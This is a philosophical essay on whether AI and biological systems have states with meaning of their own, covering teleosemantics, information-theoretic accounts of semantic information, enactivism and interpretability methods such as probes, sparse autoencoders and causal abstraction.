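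A more serious objection is that training favours only the prediction of text, so if a model's states have the function of tracking anything, it is text. Goldstein and Levinstein think this idea underlies the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat statistical patterns without understanding them. They answer that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. For example, a model would be better at continuing a physics textbook if it tracked some physics. Training for prediction would then also select for tracking the world.

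This answer shows that training could produce states about the world, but it does not show that teleosemantics would assign them that meaning. Suppose that some state of a model makes it more likely to write "melted" after a sentence about ice in a hot oven. On Millikan's theory, the state's meaning depends on the condition that explains why such states reduced the loss. The most direct explanation is that the word "melted" came next. The behaviour of ice explains the reduction only indirectly, because it is why people who write about ovens choose that word. The state would have reduced the loss just as much if the text had come from a fairy tale in which ice melted. The frog's state was useful because of food, which lies outside anything the frog sees, whereas the model's state was useful because of more text.

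Goldstein and Levinstein could reply that tracking the ice was still part of the explanation, just as tracking small, dark, moving things was part of the explanation in the frog's case. Whether it was depends on what the model's internal states do, and they rely on interpretability research for evidence about that. If a model could predict the word from superficial patterns, there would be no reason to include the ice in the explanation.

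Developers also train models to give answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters prefer true answers, truth helps to explain which states survive training, although a state that tracks what raters believe would do equally well whenever the raters are right. The case would be stronger if developers rewarded a model only when a program it wrote ran correctly. Whether a program runs correctly does not depend on anyone's opinion or on which word came next in a text, so the condition that explains the model's success would lie in the program.

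## Meaning as what a system needs in order to persist

Swampman has no evolutionary history, but he will still starve if he doesn't find food. Some theories start from needs like this and explain what a state means to a system by what the system must keep track of to go on existing. An outsider could then discover what the state means to the system without knowing its history.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give the most exact theory of this kind. They object to approaches that assign a goal to a system and call information meaningful if it serves that goal. They write that such information has meaning "for the external scientist who imputes goals to the system". This is the worry behind premise 3 of the dilemma. They also leave out selection history, because they want their definition to cover synthetic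 organisms and other things that never evolved.

### Semantic information

For Kolchinsky and Wolpert, what a system's state indicates about its environment is semantic information only if losing it would make the system worse at keeping itself in existence. To find such information, they imagine breaking the connection between systems and their surroundings. If we swapped rocks between fields, about as many would crumble within a year as if we had left them in place. Hurricanes moved to other patches of warm sea would be much the same an hour later. But if we moved birds that had hidden food to a strange part of the forest, they couldn't find the food, and more of them would die.

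To measure information, this account uses mutual information, which is how much you can learn about the state of one thing from the state of another. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true gives one bit of information.

They also need a number for how well the system persists, which they call its viability. They define it as the negative of the system's entropy S at some later time:

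V = −S = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system will be in state x at that time. Entropy is 0 if the system is certain to be in one state, and it grows as the probability spreads over more states. Entropy is useful here because there are far fewer ways to be alive than to be dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate for the bacterium *E. coli*, whose atoms have about 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements for every one that makes a living cell. If a bacterium's probability is spread over a great many arrangements, it is very unlikely to be alive.

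The last ingredient is the intervention, which they call scrambling. Let p(x, y) be the probability that the system starts in state x and its environment in state y. A full scrambling replaces this with p(x) × p(y). Each state of the system is still as common as before, and so is each state of the environment, but the two now go together only by chance. We then let both versions run until the later time and compare them:

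loss of viability = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Partial scramblings remove only some of the information by making the system unable to tell certain states of the environment apart. The amount of semantic information is the least information the system can keep with its viability unchanged.

### A forager with two bits

In an invented example, a forager starts the day with two bits of information. One specifies whether food is to the left or right, and the other whether the sky is blue or grey. All four combinations are equally likely, so the sky gives no information about the food. With the food bit intact, the forager always ends the day in the same living state. If we scramble that bit, the forager goes the wrong way half the time and dies, and its remains are equally likely to be in any of 16 other states.

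| Information left intact | State at the end of the day | Entropy | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| food and sky | alive for certain | 0 bits | 0 |
| food only | alive for certain | 0 bits | 0 |
| sky only | alive with probability 1/2, each dead state with probability 1/32 | 3 bits | −3 |
| neither | alive with probability 1/2, each dead state with probability 1/32 | 3 bits | −3 |

The entropy in the last two rows is ½ × log₂ 2 + 16 × 1/32 × log₂ 32 = 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 bits. Scrambling the food bit therefore lowers viability by 3 bits, while scrambling the sky bit doesn't change it, so only one of the forager's two bits of information is semantic.

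Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the semantic content of a system's state as what it indicates about the environment after information unnecessary for the system's survival is removed. If the forager's state was originally correlated with food on the left and a blue sky, its semantic content is that the food is on the left and the sky is as likely to be grey as blue. Unlike mutual information, semantic content is not symmetric between the forager and its environment, because the calculation considers only whether the forager survives.

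In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulation, the food is in one of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat anything in its own place or an adjacent one. It has log₂ 5 (about 2.32) bits of information. Only about 1.37 of those bits are semantic, because the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

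Scrambling is less useful for distinguishing things that always occur together, as in Fodor's frog pond. We can't remove the frog's information about food and keep its information about small, dark, moving things unless we add lead pellets, which its natural surroundings may not include.

Entropy can also give the wrong result. Suppose a well-fed forager is equally likely to be in any of eight living states, while one that misses its food always ends up in the same dead state. The living forager has an entropy of 3 bits and the dead one has 0, so starving raises measured viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. They suggest instead using the probability that the system is in a living state, but somebody would have to specify which states those are, which is extremely difficult even for *E. coli*.

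### What later simulations found

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues used expected lifetime to measure viability. Their simulated forager burns fuel as it moves, and can sense food from farther away than it can collect it. They added noise to its sensor so that it set off towards food in slightly the wrong direction, and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels. Small errors hardly affected how long it lived, but its expected lifetime dropped sharply once the noise passed what they call the semantic threshold.

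They worked out the threshold from the geometry:

information needed = log₂(π / arcsin(r/R))

If the forager can sense food at twice the distance from which it can collect it, the threshold is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. It can be up to 30° off course on either side and still pass close enough to collect the food, so it needs to know only which sixth of a full circle to aim for. The threshold was the same for four different ways of searching. We can calculate this margin of error without information theory, but the agreement gives some reason to trust the method where we can't.

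Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, simulated a bacterium that keeps swimming in a straight line unless the amount of nutrient around it falls or it senses none, in which case it moves at random. Normally it could count up to nine nutrient particles. When food was scarce, it survived nearly as often with this limit reduced to three. When food was more plentiful, it needed to count to four, because it would reach a lower limit too easily and miss changes in concentration.

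*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) studies an imaginary planet whose black and white daisies absorb or reflect sunlight, which keeps the temperature within the range they need. It leaves out the scrambling step because the calculations were too demanding, so it can measure how closely the daisies and the planet are connected, but not which connections the daisies need. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists this model among those with a semantic threshold, which seems premature. It also discusses possible experiments with synthetic cells and simple chemical replicators.

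### Errors a system can detect

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say their theory allows for misrepresentation because information can have negative value. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. But harmful information need not be false, and the bacterium seems to have correct information and to use it badly. Similarly, a worker honeybee who correctly detects a bear usually dies after stinging it, so her correct information shortens her life. A false belief can also be useful, as when a hiker who wrongly thinks a bear is following her hurries home and escapes a storm.

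In *The interactivist model* (2009), the philosopher Mark Bickhard also starts from thermodynamics but offers a better account of error. On his view, if a system would run down without some continuing activity, whatever helps keep the system going has a function for it. Representation begins when the system can keep itself going in more than one way and has to select one that suits the situation. For example, a state in a frog might indicate that flicking the tongue to the left would lead to eating. This indication is false if the flick would not lead to eating.

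According to Bickhard, a system represents something for itself only if it could detect that it was wrong. Without error detection, it could not correct its behaviour or learn from its mistakes. When a frog flicks its tongue and gets nothing to eat, the failure can affect what it does next. A frog that spits out a lead pellet and ignores the next one has detected its own mistake. On Millikan's theory, a frog that swallows the pellet is wrong even if nothing in the frog ever registers the error.

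Outsiders can also test this criterion, since a biologist can offer a frog pellets and see whether it changes its behaviour. The criterion does not obviously restart the regress of interpreters, because a difference between the expected result and the actual one can cause the frog to do something else without anyone, inside the frog or outside it, having to interpret that difference.

However, the frog registers only that its attempt to eat failed. This doesn't settle whether the frog was wrong about the object's nutritional value, size or distance, so the meaning remains rather vague. People also have beliefs they can never check, such as a belief about what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday. Bickhard requires only that errors be potentially detectable, but it is difficult to say what would make an error in that belief even potentially detectable.

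Some simple machines seem to meet the criterion too. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner drives onto its dock, senses no charging current, backs away and tries again. It has detected an error. If we still doubt that the failure matters to the robot, we need something besides error detection to explain why a failure can matter to a frog.

### Why things matter to an organism

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, think self-maintenance is the missing part. A living cell constantly produces its own parts, including the membrane around it. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this process autopoiesis, or self-production. The cell will fall apart if the process stops, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it, such as a bacterium.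 When an organism deals with its surroundings in light of what it needs, enactivists call this sense-making.

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production alone doesn't explain how conditions can be better or worse for a living cell, since a cell either produces itself or does not. He added that an organism must be able to detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and respond. This resembles Bickhard's requirement, except that the organism must detect danger to itself.

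On this view, a bacterium differs clearly from a robot vacuum cleaner. A robot with a flat battery can spend a year in a cupboard and work again once someone charges it, whereas most cells that stopped maintaining themselves for a year would no longer exist. A language model is like the robot in this respect, because its stored weights stay the same whether its last answer was right or wrong.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure can fail to capture this difference. Suppose a robot with a working gauge always finishes the day on its dock. If we scramble the gauge, the robot runs out of charge half the time and stops in one of 16 equally likely places on the floor. If we count the battery as part of the robot's environment, its viability falls by 3 bits, the same drop as the forager's.

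The enactivist claim depends on what we mean by "matter". Sugar matters to a bacterium in the sense that the bacterium will die without it. An observer can establish that, but it does not follow that the bacterium cares about sugar or that its hunger feels like anything. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, but few people would say it cares whether it goes out. Enactivists can reply that a flame does not produce its own boundary or regulate itself as a cell does. That difference is real, but we would still need an argument that a cell's organisation is enough for it to care.

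Hans Jonas, a philosopher who influenced many enactivists, thought that an observer who relied only on mathematics would miss something essential about life. *The Development of Modern Science and the Dawn of the Existential Angst* (Iacoviello, 2026) explains that Jonas was responding to the physicist James Jeans, who claimed that in light of modern science, God is only a mathematician. Such a God could calculate every event from the motions that came before it. Jonas asks what this God would find if he looked at an organism.

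An organism constantly takes in and expels matter, so it does not consist of the same particles for long. Jonas argues that it would look to the mathematical God like a wave crossing a lake. The wave is a pattern in the movements of different bits of water, and describing those movements explains it completely. But an organism is concerned with its own continued existence and, in Jonas's view, has an inner side that a description of its particles leaves out. Human beings can recognise this in other organisms because we are living bodies and know from our own experience what it is to need something.

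Evolution makes this argument more ambitious. Vogel notes that Jonas saw Darwin's theory as an extension of mechanistic physics, yet thought it contained "the germ of its own overcoming". Jonas thought that if human minds developed gradually out of simpler forms of life, we have reason to look for the beginnings of inwardness in those forms too. Big Think's *Why organisms are more than machines*, an essay by a theoretical physicist, agrees with Jonas and describes reductionism as a philosophical position rather than a scientific result, which is correct but does not show that reductionism is false.

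The mathematical God would probably miss less than Jonas suggests. He could calculate what would happen to a bird if we scrambled its information about food, and find that the bird, unlike a wave, depends on it. He could also find out whether the bird detects its own mistakes. He might still miss how hunger feels to the bird, but that is closer to Nagel's problem about experience than to the question of what the bird's states are about. Jonas's alternative is to rely on our own experience of need, which may be a good guide to dogs but is a doubtful guide to bacteria. It can also mislead us about machines, since some people feel sorry for a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps bumping into a chair.

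### Who decides what counts as persisting?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that researchers have to make several choices before they can measure semantic information, including where to draw the line between the system and its environment. A honeybee's information about the bear has a negative value if we draw the line around the bee alone, but it may have a positive value if we draw it around the hive, because her sting helps to protect the colony. Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank describe their planet with four variables, which gives 2⁴ − 2 = 14 ways to divide it into an agent and an environment. They chose the division they considered most natural.

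*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the division between system and environment as part of the observer's description, and leaves for future work whether its results hold for other plausible boundaries. Enactivists have an advantage with cells, because a cell produces its own membrane and biologists only have to find it. This does not help much in deciding where to draw the boundary of a hive, or of a spider that would starve without its web.

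Researchers also choose the time scale. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest time scales from about 100 milliseconds to about 100 years. After one minute, the invented forager would be alive whether or not it knew where the food was, and after two centuries it would be dead in either case, so neither bit would be semantic on those time scales. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) likewise notes that the result depends strictly on the time the researcher picks.

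The definition of persisting has varied from one simulation to another:

| Work | System | Measure of viability |
|---|---|---|
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | food-seeking agent | negative entropy |
| Sowinski and colleagues | forager | expected lifetime |
| Brand and colleagues | bacterium | survival rate, with losses of up to 10% ignored |
| Sowinski and colleagues | daisies | share of the habitable land they cover |

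In 2018 Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote that the scientist determines the viability function "exogenously", from outside the system. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, say instead that it comes from the system's own dynamics. Both are partly right. Once we choose expected lifetime as the viability function, only the forager and its surroundings determine how long it lives, but we are still the ones who chose that measure. Sowinski and colleagues report that other measures based on lifetime gave the same threshold, which is reassuring. But negative entropy can give a different answer about whether starving is bad for a forager.

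The problem is worse for systems that are not alive. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* discusses laboratory-made cells that are not alive and so cannot try to stay alive. It proposes measuring the information they need for a predefined task, such as making a toxin that kills cancer cells. This may be useful for medicine, but the designer chooses the goal, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert introduced their theory to avoid relying on goals chosen that way.

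They do suggest a more objective procedure, which is to look for the boundaries, time scales and starting conditions that give the most semantic information. They leave open whether to maximise the number of semantic bits, the effect of those bits on viability or some other quantity, and each choice could favour different boundaries. Even if the procedure favoured the hive over the bee, the bee could still have a perspective of her own.

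An observer may choose to ask what a bee needs to know to survive until tomorrow, but the answer still depends on the bee and its surroundings. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that the observer can pick any match she likes. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to describe meaning for the system itself, so when two boundaries give opposite answers, they need a reason to treat one boundary as the system's own.

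### Needing information and understanding it

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues write that relevance and meaning can be considered synonymous in this setting. That is a reasonable stipulation for a forager whose only concern is to stay alive, but for people, information can have one without the other. A woman's immune cells distinguish bacteria from her own tissues, and she would probably die if someone scrambled this information, yet she may know nothing about it. She can also see that the sky is blue, and think about why, even if knowing this makes no difference to how long she lives.

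*Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* uses a similar contrast between a bird's hidden food and the colour of the sky. It notes that the sky's colour is not meaningless in general and could matter to the bird in other circumstances. If so, the bird's state could be about the sky before those circumstances arose. Semantic information would then identify which of a system's states matter for its survival, rather than which are about something.

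Needing information is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim otherwise. They say their framework sidesteps the question of what internal representations a system uses. Bickhard's criterion comes closer to capturing understanding, because a system that can detect its own mistakes has some access to whether its states are correct. But a frog might use this access only to adjust its next snap.

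A person who knows where the food is can fetch it, tell a friend, hide it from the dog or plan tomorrow's lunch. Other people can observe these varied uses, which are better evidence that the meaning is available to her than her need to eat is. A hunger striker knows where the food is and uses that knowledge to stay away from it.

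## Reading meanings off a neural network from outside

Researchers can examine a neural network far more thoroughly than they can examine a person or a frog. They can record every number in it, change any of them and rerun it as often as they like. They still have to interpret the numbers, and two older warnings about computer programs apply to that task.

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. If a programmer calls her program's main loop UNDERSTAND, she may mislead a lot of people, including herself. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether she could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

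The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith described a related mistake, which he called an inscription error, in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). Theorists make this error when they project their own categories onto a system and then treat those categories as something they discovered in it. For example, an engineer might notice that a robot vacuum cleaner is in one state in the kitchen and another in the hall. If she names the states "kitchen" and "hall", she may conclude that the robot divides the home into rooms, when it only distinguishes tiles from carpet.

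If she renames the "kitchen" state G0034, she can still record when the robot enters that state and what it does as a result. That might reveal her mistake, because the robot would also enter G0034 in a tiled bathroom. Researchers gather the same two kinds of evidence about neural networks.

### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise something from these activations. To look for information about cats in a network that processes pictures, they record its activations h for many pictures with and without cats. They then adjust a list of weights w and a number b until, as far as possible,

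w · h + b > 0

for the pictures with cats and for no others. If the probe also works on new pictures, the activations carry information about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this is relevant evidence if representing something is a matter of carrying information about it.

A probe's success at extracting information from a network's activations is not evidence that the network uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that researchers have drawn different conclusions from such success, for example that the representations are good or that the information is easy to extract. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's output changes.

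Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to detect from its activations which tiles were on which squares. When they changed the activations that corresponded to a black tile on square e4 so that they corresponded to a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

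Li's probes were trained to detect black and white tiles and had to be non-linear, that is, more complicated than the formula above. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well if they were trained to detect the current player's tiles and the opponent's tiles instead. The network's activations fitted these categories better than the researchers' original choice of black and white. So the risk of an inscription error was real, but further experiments could correct such an error.

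Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to look for a single fact in a language model. The model normally completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer was especially effective at bringing "Paris" back. When researchers retrain such a layer to produce "Rome", the model also tells people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome.

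Chalmers reports that the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower's name. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could name the city when given the tower, or the tower when given the city. If we give the edited state a neutral name, such as G0034, we know that it makes "Rome" more likely after a range of prompts about the Eiffel Tower, which is interesting but less than a belief about where the tower is.

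### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Probes find only what researchers look for, a limitation that sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Researchers look at the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Since there can be tens of thousands of features, they usually get a language model to write the labels.

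Researchers also use a language model to check the labels. They give the model a label and some passages with certain words marked, and it predicts whether the feature is active on those words. If its predictions are usually correct, the label gets a high score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested automated interpretability on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and random versions and sampled 100 features from each. In the larger models, the labels for the random versions often scored about as well as those for the trained ones. But scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a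 trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so not everything scored highly.

The features of the random networks were mostly simple. Many were active on only one or a few tokens, so a label such as "the word Tuesday" would be accurate. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract, but the scores did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues' result means that a label can fit a feature well even when the pattern comes from the text and the network has learned nothing about it. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

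### Swapping one step of a computation

A more demanding method tests several states at once. Researchers propose an algorithm and ask whether the network's states affect one another as the algorithm's steps do. If so, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, roughly a simpler description that gets the causes and effects right. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second:

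(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results.

They also describe a small network, built by hand, that works this way. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, the first four units inside it are:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

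h₁ and h₂ are equal only if the first pair match, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first step. h₃ and h₄ correspond to the second step in the same way. To test this, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, but replace some of its activations with the values those activations had on another input.

| Run | x₁, x₂ | x₃, x₄ | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Answer |
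|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| Second input | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | no |
| First input, with h₃ and h₄ from the second | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes |

Neither input alone gives the answer yes. Under the algorithm, the combination should, because it has a matching first pair and the result "match" for the second. If the network also outputs yes, it passes the test. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report the proportion of tests passed, called interchange intervention accuracy.

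Networks that learn the task from examples are less tidy. In one that Geiger and colleagues discuss, researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to separate groups of units, because each step was spread over many units at once. They needed an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the activations into an equally long list of new values. They could then swap some of the new values between two runs and translate the result back into activations:

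h_new = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_first), φ(h_second)))

A rotation was enough for this network. It is like describing positions in a town by distances along and across the main street instead of north and east. But researchers usually train such a map, adjusting φ until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm requires. If φ can be as complicated as they like, it is unclear whether a good score reflects the network or φ.

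### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this worry is justified. If there is no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so that one could list them one by one. This is true of finite strings of text.
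2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable in practice, though they admit that the second and third can fail. The second condition means that the activations identify the input, even if the network doesn't use most of that information. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input and calculate whatever value the algorithm would have reached by that point. The third condition means that some pattern of activations always gives the answer the algorithm requires after a swap, and the map can translate the swapped values into that pattern.

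This case is worse than Putnam's rock because the network responds correctly to every swap, whereas the rock only went through the right states once. Chalmers requires a system to have separate parts, but the alignment map creates new parts by mixing the old ones. His requirement therefore excludes this case only if the parts must be physical regions.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They gave random weights to a small network for the task with two pairs. With their most complicated map, the network passed over 80% of the interchange tests. Guessing would pass about half, since there are only two possible answers.

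They then used Pythia models on a task about names. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, and answers with the other name. Randomly initialised models of every size they tried passed 100% of the tests, despite being unable to do the task at all. These models do not satisfy even the fifth condition, so the map must have supplied the ability they lacked.

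The maps did not work with every algorithm. Another algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object and does everything else in one step. No map that Sutter and colleagues trained got much above 50% with it, even on networks that had learned the task. The researchers think a more powerful map would have succeeded.

### What changes when a network learns

The most useful result on who picks the match comes from Sutter and colleagues, who tested a Pythia model with 410 million parameters at many points in its training. The model began to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout, even before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. Linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with its performance.

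The researchers used the same kinds of map throughout, so the choice of maps cannot explain why the simple ones started to work as the model learned the task. The network had changed in a way that made this algorithm easier to find. If researchers supplied all the meaning themselves, there would be no reason for training to make it easier to find. This doesn't prove that the algorithm is the correct reading. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

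An obvious reply to the theorem is therefore to allow only simple maps, but it is hard to decide how simple they must be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complicated probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. They proposed several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise, but never settled on one.

Insisting on linear maps would also miss some real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. They stored the sequence as a sum of vectors, where each vector's direction encoded a symbol and its length encoded the symbol's position. Someone who looked for each position with a linear map would not find it. The choice of map can also affect conclusions about where a network does something. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps did much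 worse in the third layer than in the first, but the difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

Testing a map on new inputs is more promising. A map of how the model finds the right person in the name task should not depend on which names are used. Sutter and colleagues trained their map on one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on another.

### Thousands of explanations for six units

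Rival readings can arise even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was true.

They first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates while staying consistent with the activations, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 places that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

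As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. The number fell as networks had to compute more logical functions at once, at least up to four, perhaps because a network with more to do has fewer spare parts.

Two readings of a network do not always conflict, since the network may calculate the same thing in two places. But such duplication can hardly explain tens of thousands of interpretations of six units, and Méloux and colleagues count most of them as incompatible. Choosing the simplest interpretations still left more than one.

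They also ask whether anyone needs a unique explanation. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any reading that lets her do it. But readings that differ on the steps of a computation also differ on what the intermediate states are about, so what those states mean to the network remains open. It is also uncertain how far the result extends to language models, which are much larger and learn far more complicated tasks.

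In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. If the variants resemble the other network at least as closely as they resemble their own original, the two networks probably work in the same way. The method produces a score, and a value near 1 means that it cannot tell the two networks apart.

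They checked this on networks built to decide whether ten numbers were the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. Some worked by sorting and others by counting. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had found that the two families used different circuits.

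This is further evidence that networks differ in ways that don't depend on anyone's labels. But Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's, so they rely on the same assumption that Sutter's theorem calls into question. Two networks can also share an interpretation without anyone knowing what their states are about.

### A reading that works for new cases

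In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that researchers can find in it with a suitable map, because they can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does.

Their example is a circuit for the task with two pairs. It first checks whether the first pair match, giving a result D₁. It then computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs, without a separate step for the second pair. But the second pair match exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so an alignment map can still find the missing step in the circuit. To intervene on that step, though, researchers sometimes have to replace the rule that produces D₂ instead of just setting a value.

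Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. She might compare each pair and then compare the results, or she might have learned the final answers for shapes and faces in one step, like the circuit. Both hypotheses fit everything she has done so far, but only the first gives us reason to expect that she can do the task with arrows as soon as she can tell whether two arrows point the same way.

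Geiger and colleagues conclude that a good mapping should help predict what a system does with new inputs and how it continues to learn. A mapping that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to help. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate the steps of an algorithm in language models. This helped them predict when the models would get new versions of a task right.

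They also say that good explanations depend on the interests of the people who want them. This makes the account depend on the observer again, but only in a limited way, because people can choose whether to care about arrows but not whether the child gets them right. This counts against premise 3 of the dilemma. However, several matches may still predict equally well, and then this reply gives no reason to prefer one.

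### Criteria for representation and belief

Several philosophers have proposed conditions that a state should meet before anyone says what it represents. Jacqueline Harding suggested three in 2023. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest four for the narrower case of belief. The two lists overlap:

| Requirement | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein |
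|---|---|---|
| The state goes with what it is supposed to represent | information | accuracy |
| The system uses the state to do the task | use | use |
| The state could be wrong | misrepresentation | not a separate condition |
| The state fits the system's other beliefs, so that it doesn't treat a sentence and its denial as both true | none | coherence |
| The same way of reading the state works for different subjects | none | uniformity |

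In the three-step algorithm for the task with two pairs, the result of the second comparison satisfies all of Harding's conditions. It correlates with whether the items in the second pair match, and the last step uses it. If someone sets it to "different" when the items match, both that result and the answer are wrong.

Only the use condition directly concerns what the system does with the state. A probe can show that a state carries information or is accurate even if the network doesn't use what the probe finds. Uniformity mainly rules out readings tailored to one topic. Coherence concerns relations among the system's own states, but those states could be coherent without affecting its behaviour.

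Misrepresentation is harder to classify. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the three-step algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. We could say that the network misrepresents this pair, or that it perfectly follows a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception. The second description fits better, but it rules out error, just as "cat or small fox" did for Joan. We could justify the first description by finding that the larger system treats the wrong answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. The condition would then also concern the system's own use, much as Bickhard proposed.

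*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its conditions because it holds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The objection has some force, because researchers usually choose the task. If a state helps the model with that task but plays no part in anything else the model does, the researchers have learned little about how the system as a whole uses it.

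Even careful tests of how a network uses a state may not settle what the state is about. Changing the Othello network's activations for e4 changes its moves, but those activations might be about the tile on e4 or only about which moves that tile makes legal. When two things always occur together, an intervention can show that a state affects the network's behavior without showing which of the two the state is about.

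### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to identify more than the concepts active in a model. If the concepts of killing and humans are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because it matters whether the model has it as a goal or believes that someone else does. Beliefs, goals and similar states are propositional attitudes, and he calls the attempt to identify them propositional interpretability.

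His long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of leading to a win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end.

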